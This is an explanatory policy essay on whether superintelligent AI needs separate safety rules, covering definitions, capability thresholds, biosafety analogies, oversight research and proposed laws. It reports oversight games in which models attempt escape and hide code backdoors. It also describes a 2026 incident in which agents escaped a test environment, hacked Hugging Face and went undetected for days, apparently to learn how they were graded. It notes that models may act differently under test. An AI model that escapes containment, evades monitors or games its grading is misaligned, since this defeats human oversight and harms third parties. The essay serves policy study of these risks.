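# Superintelligent AI as a separate category in safety policy: definitions, thresholds, tests and commitments

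## What does "superintelligence" mean, and how are AI systems sorted by risk now?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, but companies are working towards one. Meta opened a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, and the startup's only goal is to build superintelligence safely. Some AI companies, researchers and lawmakers want separate, stricter rules for superintelligence. Others reply that AI capability grows gradually, that weaker systems already do harm, and that nobody can say where superintelligence begins.

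### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine". He defined this as a machine that can far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work (quoted in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good). From this definition alone, he concluded that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. Those machines would design better ones in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make. Good thought it more likely than not that someone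 would build one within the twentieth century.

Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. Good's argument doesn't specify how fast it would happen or how large each step would be. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that such a loop could in principle make AI progress faster than exponential. They add that in finite systems, friction usually slows growth long before it runs away, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point AI progress would start to slow, because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

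The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its usual meaning in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted creative scientific work, wisdom and the ability to deal with people among those fields. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do many things no individual can, because they are not intellects and are much worse than a single brain at some tasks, such as holding a conversation. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* kept the core of this definition and made the term widely known.

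Bostrom also expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. Even without better software, the same AI would think twice as fast if processor speed doubled in 18 months. A few more doublings would produce what he called weak superintelligence, a mind with human abilities that thinks much faster. Skills would also spread quickly, since one AI could copy what another had learned without repeating the training. He was less sure about dates, and in a 2008 postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50%.

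### AGI, narrow systems and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median human. They define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, a much higher standard than AGI and also higher than Bostrom's. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the date because people with better tools can do more, so a standard that let the experts use the newest AI would rise with every new system.

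A machine that outperformed every individual scientist in every field would therefore meet Bostrom's definition but could still fail the DeepMind test. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system that reached only expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably still be a form of superintelligence. They see intelligence as a continuum, based on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The score has no natural break between AGI and superintelligence, so any cut-off is a choice. Legal definitions differ further. A US executive order of September 2026 applies the name "Super Intelligence" to all artificial intelligence.

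AGI and superintelligence are both broad, unlike the many programs that beat everyone at one thing. Computers have long outdone people at arithmetic. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists, but it can do nothing else. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents a widely used grid that rates performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the skill, and generality is how many tasks it does that well.

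| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
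| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this cell is superintelligence) |

The bottom row includes both the chess program Stockfish and a superintelligence, though they have little else in common. The last column dates from 2023, and AI has advanced considerably since then. A general rating describes only the minimum level a system reaches on most tasks, so a "competent" system may be superhuman at some of them.

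*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, reports finding no principled argument that AI progress would stop at the human level, and cites the close link between computing power and capability as evidence that it will not. Digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power. Their owners can speed them up, copy them with everything they have learned, and pool the experience of many copies. Superintelligence would still face physical and mathematical limits, and Genewein and colleagues stress that it would not be all-knowing or all-powerful.

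### What the strongest models can do in December 2026

The strongest models now settle famous open problems, rewrite large programs and find security flaws by the hundred. Genewein and colleagues list several cases. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-produced refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many claims that particular computing problems are hard. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). An engineer used AI to translate Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. OpenAI's AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of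 the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the code at the major AI companies. Performance is still uneven, or "jagged", across tasks. Genewein and colleagues judge current models to be superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

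This unevenness matters for safety. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system gains its skills can be dangerous, for example if it masters chemical engineering before it reasons well about ethics. An average score would hide such a gap. Falling costs also matter, because an ability that only the richest companies can afford now may later be within reach of almost anyone. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten.

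### What a category does in safety policy

A category in safety policy attaches duties to a class of things. It determines who has the duties, when they begin, and who bears the burden of proof when the facts are unclear. Laboratories that handle microbes have used such categories for decades. The US biosafety manual dates from 1984, and its sixth edition has four biosafety levels, which ABSA International's *Summary of Changes* (2021) lists as BSL-1 to BSL-4. At the lowest level, staff may need to do little more than wash their hands and follow ordinary good practice. The highest level, according to Florida State University's page *BSL-4*, is for dangerous and exotic agents that may spread through the air, cause life-threatening disease and have no vaccine or therapy. The Marburg virus is one such agent. At this level, according to a chart from North Dakota State University (NDSU), staff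 change clothes on the way in and shower on the way out. They work in enclosed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply, inside a separate building or an isolated zone.

The duties fall on the laboratory and apply from the moment it handles the agent. The burden of proof is the most instructive part for AI. Under the rules in the NDSU chart, a little-studied virus closely related to one that requires BSL-4 stays at BSL-4 until there are data to justify another level, so whoever wants lighter precautions has to produce the evidence. A rule on superintelligence also needs a default for doubtful cases, requiring either the developer to show that a system is safe or a regulator to show that it is not.

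Biosafety also shows how risk categories can mislead. A draft of the fourth edition of the WHO's laboratory manual reported that earlier editions had led people to think a microbe's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level, when the actual risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. The US manual, the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, 6th edition, is advisory. Its foreword says that its core principle is risk assessment, since no single document can cover every combination of risks and precautions. An AI model's danger likewise depends on its tools, users and safeguards as well as its raw ability. The two cases differ in that a laboratory can often look up what a known virus does before ordering a sample, whereas an AI developer learns much of what a new model can do only after training it.

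### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

Current AI rules mostly sort models by what they can do in a few dangerous fields, and general intelligence plays little part. For biological weapons, for example, a developer first describes a path to catastrophe, such as a person with basic training using a model to make a pathogen. It then works out what abilities the model would need to make that path possible, and sets the threshold there. To test the model, biologists write questions, and novices attempt tasks with and without its help. The developer tries to draw out the model's full ability so that the results do not understate it. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must tighten security around its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and limit what users can get from it. If these safeguards are not good enough, the developer holds back the release or stops development.

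This is largely the pattern companies chose for their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy as of December 2025. Nine used capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Public rules now take a similar approach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Amodei compares frontier models, the most capable at a given time, to airliners. He wants to go beyond disclosure, with compulsory testing and audits and the power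 to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

A threshold is the level of capability, or of a stand-in such as the amount of computation used in training, at which stricter rules apply. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, is the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A trigger is an observation that requires a named party to take a stated action. Under Amazon's policy, the development team must apply safeguards when a test shows that a model has crossed a critical threshold. Without a trigger, nobody has to do anything when a model passes a threshold.

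A precursor capability is an ability that people expect to appear before superintelligence and lead towards it. The standard example is AI that can do the work of human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think such AI would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. According to METR, automated AI research is already one of the three dangers that company policies most often cover, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

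A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer that wants to sell a model to hospitals might argue that the model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and cite trials in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it. The developer then bears the burden of proof, as does a laboratory that wants to move a virus out of BSL-4.

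Most of these thresholds mark a particular danger, and a model can reach one while remaining mediocre at much else. A rule for superintelligence would have to cover a system that surpasses people at nearly everything, perhaps including testing and containing it. This raises three questions. Should such systems have separate rules from current models? Where should the line be, given that capability rises gradually and unevenly? What must developers and governments do when a system comes near it?

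## Should superintelligent systems have rules separate from those for current models?

### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever asked for special rules for superintelligence. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. They defined superintelligence only loosely, as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

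Their plan had three parts. First, the leading developers would coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Second, an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability or computing resources. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Third, researchers would have to learn how to make a superintelligence safe, which nobody yet knew how to do. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of this regime, and individual countries could follow.

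OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. It considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, and worried that applying similar standards to them would "water down the focus" on more dangerous systems. The proposal's strict rules above a high threshold and light rules below it need separate justification, since someone can accept special rules for superintelligence and still think that current models need more regulation than OpenAI suggested.

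### Can people check a system more capable than themselves?

Current safety practice depends on people judging what a model does. They grade its answers in training, read the code it writes and decide whether a test result is worrying. If the model is far more capable than its graders, they may approve harmful work because they can't recognise the harm. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. One common proposal is to use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

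Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this works as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games, each between a "Guard" that tries to keep control and a "Houdini" that tries to escape it. They gave every model an Elo score in each role, using the rating system familiar from chess. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

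1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. As a measure of general ability they took ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then worked out how skill in each game rises with general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
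|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one secret killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a hidden flaw in a program | System under oversight | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

The success rates are for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the chances at each step multiplied together. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the best result in each game, and the overseer still failed more than 80% of the time in every game except Debate. The success rate in Debate is higher only because a judge who guesses is right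 half the time. Success rates fall further as the capability gap between the trusted model and the target widens.

The third column is more encouraging because it shows that in three of the four games, extra ability helped the overseer more than the system it oversaw. Stronger judges were more accurate, for instance, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading judges. Even in Backdoor Code, stronger models were no better at hiding the flaws in their programs, only more likely to write flawed programs that still passed their ordinary tests. In these games, the overseer seems to lose mostly because it is weaker, not because deception has a built-in advantage.

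These are simple games, and the models deceived only because they were prompted to. Role-playing an escape is also very different from carrying one out. The percentages can't be used to predict how people would fare against a real superintelligence, but they are a reason to doubt that a chain of trusted models would solve the problem by itself.

Later experiments, mostly on debate, have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of a technical claim in front of non-experts. Topics included mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The judges chose the correct statement out of two 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Their accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one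 answer. Taking a weighted combination of several people's votes gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, though about a third of the judgments were still wrong.

AI judges did not benefit as reliably. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. This matters because developers want to automate much of their oversight. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative in which the AI advisers try to settle their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, it improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but slightly worsened those of stronger judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that AI-written critiques can also help people find flaws in summaries and code, though the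 critics sometimes invent problems. So far, no method works well for every kind of judge.

An important objection is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A computer could verify OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis no matter how capable the system that produced it was. But few answers can be checked this way. No program can confirm that a new drug is safe or that an economic policy is wise, and people would want a superintelligence's help with such questions.

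People also gradually lose the ability to check AI's work, one task at a time. The human judges in the debate experiment already struggled with claims from a model that is now a year old. This difficulty is a reason for stricter rules wherever people can't check important work, including some work by current models. It supports a separate category only for systems whose work people couldn't check on most tasks.

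### What if a failure cannot be corrected?

Many safety rules exist because something went wrong. Engineers study a crash, find its cause and change the design, which works because society survives the crash. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, thinks this method would fail for such a system. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and it expects human extinction as a result. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI brought the argument to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If MIRI is right, a regulator that waits for evidence of serious harm will act too late.

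Much smaller risks also add up. Suppose that each release of a superintelligent system has a 1% chance of causing a failure that nobody can undo. If the releases are independent, the chance of no such failure in 50 releases is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

or about 61%. Engels and colleagues give a general formula for repeated risks of this kind and derive a "half-life" from it, the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to one half. At 1% per release, the half-life is 69 releases. At 0.1%, it is 693. They point out that good policy could reduce how often people take the risk, as well as the risk on each occasion.

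The assumption of independence hides a great deal. It treats each release like a new roll of a hundred-sided die, but developers reuse their training methods, tests and safeguards, so one flaw could affect many releases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared method is flawed, in which case each release has a 10% chance of disaster, and a 90% chance that the method is sound and no release fails. The risk of any one release, taken alone, is still 1%. But the chance of 50 safe releases is now

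0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^50 ≈ 0.90

or about 90%. The outlook is better, and nearly all the danger now lies in whether the method works. In that case, the best precaution is to examine the method thoroughly before the first release. If the risks really were independent, it would be more important to make fewer releases.

If the risk of each release is independent, 50 safe releases don't change the estimated risk of the next one. In the shared-method example, by contrast, they would reduce the chance that the method is flawed from 10% to about 0.06%. The risk could also change over time. If it doubled to 2% after the first 25 releases because the systems had become more capable, the chance of 50 safe releases would fall to 47%. If engineers halved it to 0.5% instead, the chance would rise to 69%.

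The 1% figure is only an illustration, and expert estimates of the chance of losing control differ enormously. Engels and colleagues report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put it at 10–20%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible. If each release carried a 10% risk, the chance that 50 independent releases would all be safe would be 0.5%. That chance would rise to 99.85% if the risk per release were 3 in 100,000, which, according to an apocryphal story, was the highest risk of the first nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept. These calculations cannot settle the dispute because nobody knows how to measure the risk per release.

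Some critics, including the AAUP-NC Critical AI Policy Project in *We Can Totally Just Unplug It, and Also We Should* (2026), think that people could simply switch a dangerous system off. The paper also rejects the idea of general intelligence as an unrigorous fiction that grew out of IQ testing. That second criticism has little force here, because a system could outperform people at almost every intellectual task without having a single underlying faculty of intelligence. Switching a system off is a serious option, but only if someone notices the danger in time and has the authority and will to act.

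Irreversible harm is also possible without superintelligence. A pathogen made with the help of a weaker model could spread beyond anyone's control, and a developer cannot take back model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Strict rules would make sense for any AI that could cause such harm, however intelligent it is. Supporters of a separate category can answer that a superintelligence with the wrong goals, unlike a pathogen, might resist correction. How much this strengthens their case depends on whether MIRI is right about those goals.

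### Do tests on weaker systems predict what stronger ones will do?

A developer can test only the systems it has. MIRI doubts that developers can learn much about later systems from these tests, because AI sometimes passes through the range of human ability very quickly. In the board game Go, according to MIRI, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player after three days of training.

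Engels and colleagues model a system's skill at their games in three stages, which may explain why such jumps can come as a surprise. At first, the system cannot do a task at all. Once it passes a minimum level, its skill rises steadily until there is nothing left to gain. The researchers saw this pattern when AI models wrote programs to play a simple counting game. In the first stage, every test gives the same poor score, however close the system is to the point where its skill starts to rise. A model that fails to sabotage its developer's code may therefore be trustworthy, or it may be slightly too weak to do it.

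As AI systems become more skilled, their behaviour may also change. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that many AI safety researchers expect agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to learn to reason covertly. If they did, safety would become harder to judge as capability rose. A model that recognises a safety test might also behave better during the test than elsewhere.

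On the other hand, progress may be fast without being sudden. Even the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within years, has no sudden jumps in its model. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares the curve of AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one before but the slope is still too steep to ski down. If the curve is smooth, developers can use it to forecast what the next model will do.

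That works better for average ability than for particular dangers. Developers don't test at every level of ability, since each major model is a step up from the last. Average ability can also rise smoothly while one dangerous skill improves very fast. In September 2026, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the best-known critics of predictions about superintelligence, admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity because they had paid too little attention to its unevenness.

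All of this is true of any new frontier model, so the sensible response is to repeat the tests after every large gain in capability and to leave a margin for error. Superintelligence would make testing harder in one respect, because experts could no longer use their own skill to judge whether a test is hard enough. They can do this for weaker systems, but a superintelligent system would be better than they are at everything in the test.

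### Are strict rules easier to justify for a few systems?

Licences, inspections and the power to stop a project are heavy burdens, which are easier to defend if they fall on a handful of rich companies than if they fall on every university and startup. This was part of OpenAI's reasoning in 2023. One of its critics, Matt O'Shaughnessy, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned that compulsory licences for training advanced AI would make it hard for small businesses and open-source projects to compete with large companies (O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*). His warning unintentionally supports OpenAI's reasoning, because a sufficiently high threshold would spare most of these businesses and projects.

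The argument from small numbers is strongest in the first few years, because the number of systems above the threshold may not stay small. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold each year. If the cost of building a given system fell at the same rate, it would drop to about a thousandth in five years, and thousands of organisations might then be able to afford what only a few can now. Legislators would have to apply the strict rules to all of them or raise the threshold, which would exempt systems they had previously thought too dangerous to leave alone.

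A high threshold also suits companies whose models fall below it. According to O'Shaughnessy, when Altman proposed a licensing scheme to Congress in 2023, he said it was "not for what these models are capable of today". He dismissed questions about privacy and copyright, which already affected OpenAI's business. The voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House that year likewise applied only to models more powerful than any then in existence. In O'Shaughnessy's view, they largely spared the companies from responsibility for the products they were already selling.

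### Does a separate category distract from present harms?

OpenAI said in 2023 that society must deal with the risks of current AI as well as those of superintelligence, but O'Shaughnessy argues that governments have limited attention, money and political capital, so in practice they have to choose. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) concludes that extreme risks are possible but that more urgent harms should come first. O'Shaughnessy adds that fear of superintelligence can push leaders towards costly measures, such as harsher restrictions on technology exports to China. This fear also moves decisions into security forums such as the US National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say.

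O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The danger may be real whatever their motives, but those motives are a good reason to look closely at what a proposed threshold would exempt.

Events since 2023 only partly support the worry that attention to extreme risks distracts governments from regulating current systems. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act already impose duties on the developers of today's most capable models. But the California law is mainly about catastrophes and does little for the privacy and civil rights issues that O'Shaughnessy wanted governments to address.

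His technical doubts have held up less well. He suggested that supposed AI discoveries were really the work of scientists who had put old problems into a form that AI could handle, but in 2026 AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport still has doubts. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. If Newport is right, a rule that applies only to superintelligence will never apply to anything, and will do little harm beyond wasting the time spent writing it. The rule would do more harm if it used a stand-in such as training compute, because it could then catch large systems that are nowhere near superintelligent.

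### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the most developed case against treating superintelligence as a special category. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. The paper puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products, and people and organisations then have to learn to use them. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

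Part of their objection is that intelligence has no single scale, and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more. People owe their power largely to their tools, which now include AI, so a contest between an AI and an unaided person is a poor guide to who will be in control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they add that many limits on AI lie outside the system, in laws, institutions and the slow pace of real-world experiments. An AI could not remove these by improving its own design. They therefore want policy to focus on how people deploy AI and to make society resilient to many kinds of shock. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal, since its main harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

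The AI Futures Project answers the point about definitions by comparing intelligence to size. People can argue about whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is. Similarly, it argues, intelligence is difficult to compare near the human level and easy to compare far above it. This is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it is less help to a regulator, who has to decide about systems only slightly over the threshold and can't wait until the difference is obvious.

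The two sides also disagree about how fast AI is spreading. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, only one percentage point more than the year before. These figures measure different things, and neither is much evidence of how fast AI spreads within AI companies, where adoption would matter most for superintelligence. These companies are the first users of their own models and face few of the obstacles that slow down a hospital.

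That is why AI-run research matters so much to the dispute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI capable of building its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor think external limits would still hold, but they concede in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. So even these critics identify a development that should strengthen the case for separate rules.

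### What did the July 2026 incident show?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a closed environment during a security test, reached the internet and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that some of OpenAI's most advanced models powered the agent. It later emerged that hundreds of agents had taken part. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, they were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that the break-in went undiscovered for several days. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have since opened inquiries.

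None of the agents was superintelligent. OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have placed them under the light rules, with no compulsory audits. Critics of a separate category can fairly say that the harm occurred while policymakers were still debating a more distant danger. Many cybersecurity specialists blame the company for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and say known methods would have prevented the hack. They want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

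Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling an agent "rogue" draws attention away from the managers who decided how to build and test it, and may give the company a ready-made defence. Talk of superintelligence could have the same effect if it makes an ordinary management failure look like the first sign of an uncontrollable machine.

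Supporters of separate rules can also cite the incident. The agents got past their own developer's restrictions, and nobody noticed for days. A more capable system might go undetected for longer. The harm also occurred during testing, so a rule that took effect only when a company released a model would have come too late.

This last fact damaged an important part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Their 2025 guide said that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. A year later, they acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In 2025, control (measures that limit what an AI can do, whatever its goals are) also did not seem particularly hard to them. They now call it an unsolved problem, but are "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep pace with AI's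 abilities if companies and governments invest enough in it.

They still see support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. This is how a society would learn from small failures before large ones. But the clumsiness of these agents is weak evidence about stronger agents, and a warning is useful only if companies act on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses misalignment in training as well as gaps in the company's safeguards, so better security is probably only part of the answer.

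The incident is strong evidence against light rules for current models. It is much weaker evidence about whether superintelligence needs additional rules of its own, because better precautions would have stopped these agents but might not stop a far more capable system.

### A graded scale with superintelligence at the top

A middle position is to have one scale for all advanced AI, with duties that increase at each level and superintelligence at the top. Biosafety laboratories already work this way, and Anthropic has numbered AI Safety Levels. Developers of current frontier models would have obligations such as running safety tests, containing the models securely during those tests and reporting incidents promptly. More capable systems would also need outside inspection. At the top level, the burden of proof would shift to the developer, who could not go ahead until they had shown that the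 system was safe.

The main advantage of a scale is that errors in classifying a system do less harm. Under OpenAI's 2023 plan, a system just below the threshold would have been exempt from audits and licences, so a small measurement error could have had huge consequences. With several levels, if a regulator places a system one level too low, its developer still has most of the duties it should have. Developers also have less reason to keep a model just under a threshold.

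A scale replaces one disputed boundary with several, and a model with uneven abilities is hard to place on it. A regulator could place each system by its most dangerous ability, which would fit Kapoor and Narayanan's advice to defend separately against specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But superintelligence is dangerous partly because of its breadth, so the top level would need its own test.

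Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of compromises between their view and that of the AI Futures Project, because they think the two rest on different ideas of how technology changes society and a mixture could easily be inconsistent. But they consider agreement on policy more important than agreement on beliefs. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes their plans for an early warning system that would detect when AI agents cross important capability thresholds. Someone who expects superintelligence soon and someone who thinks it impossible could both support such a system, for different reasons.

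The research organisation RAND recommends a similar approach for the United States. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), RAND advises the government to keep its options open because nobody knows how AI will develop. The government should invest now in ways to see what frontier systems can do, technology for verifying agreements, regulatory expertise and emergency plans. Most of this would be useful even if AI never gets far beyond its present abilities and the highest level of the scale remains empty.

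Rapid progress is the greatest difficulty for a graded scale. In 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would begin improving itself rapidly within two to ten years. A system could then climb several levels between rounds of tests, so the strictest duties would have to apply before anyone had confirmed that it belonged at the top level.

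## Which definition of superintelligence could a regulator apply?

A graded scale needs a rule for deciding which systems reach its top level, and a ban on superintelligence needs such a rule even more. Bostrom could leave readers to judge what "practically every field" covered, but a regulator has to decide whether a particular system is superintelligent and defend that decision in court. Two regulators who examine the same system should also reach the same answer, and most published definitions of superintelligence are too loose to ensure that.

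### Definitions in use

The table below compares seven definitions, beginning with the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 petition, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want superintelligence prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, a 2026 summary of a US bill). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty to postpone superintelligence.

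The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, has two rows because its wording changed. The earlier wording is from Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which accompanied their announcement on 3 September. The later wording follows Stan's (2026) account of the bill's text in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The last row is from a US executive order, as Bello (2026) quotes it in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*.

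| Definition | Wording | Comparison group | Breadth | Does potential capability count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | Outperforms all humans | Everyone, including the best at each task | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Yes, if tests demonstrate it; nobody need be using the system |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans | Everyone | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Not stated |
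| Scher and colleagues | "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" | "Humans", with no further detail | All cognitive tasks | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues | Exceeds large groups of experts | Tens of thousands of experts with the technology of 2010 | Virtually all tasks | Not stated |
| The Act, summary of 3 September | Can "match or exceed human cognitive performance", or can disempower humanity | "Human", with no further detail | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Yes, if someone could easily modify the system to do it |
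| The Act, bill of 23 September | Beats human cognitive performance, or can destroy or disempower humanity | "Human", with no further detail | Most domains or tasks | Yes in the second test, which requires only the ability to do harm |
| Executive order of 29 September | "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" | None | None | Irrelevant |

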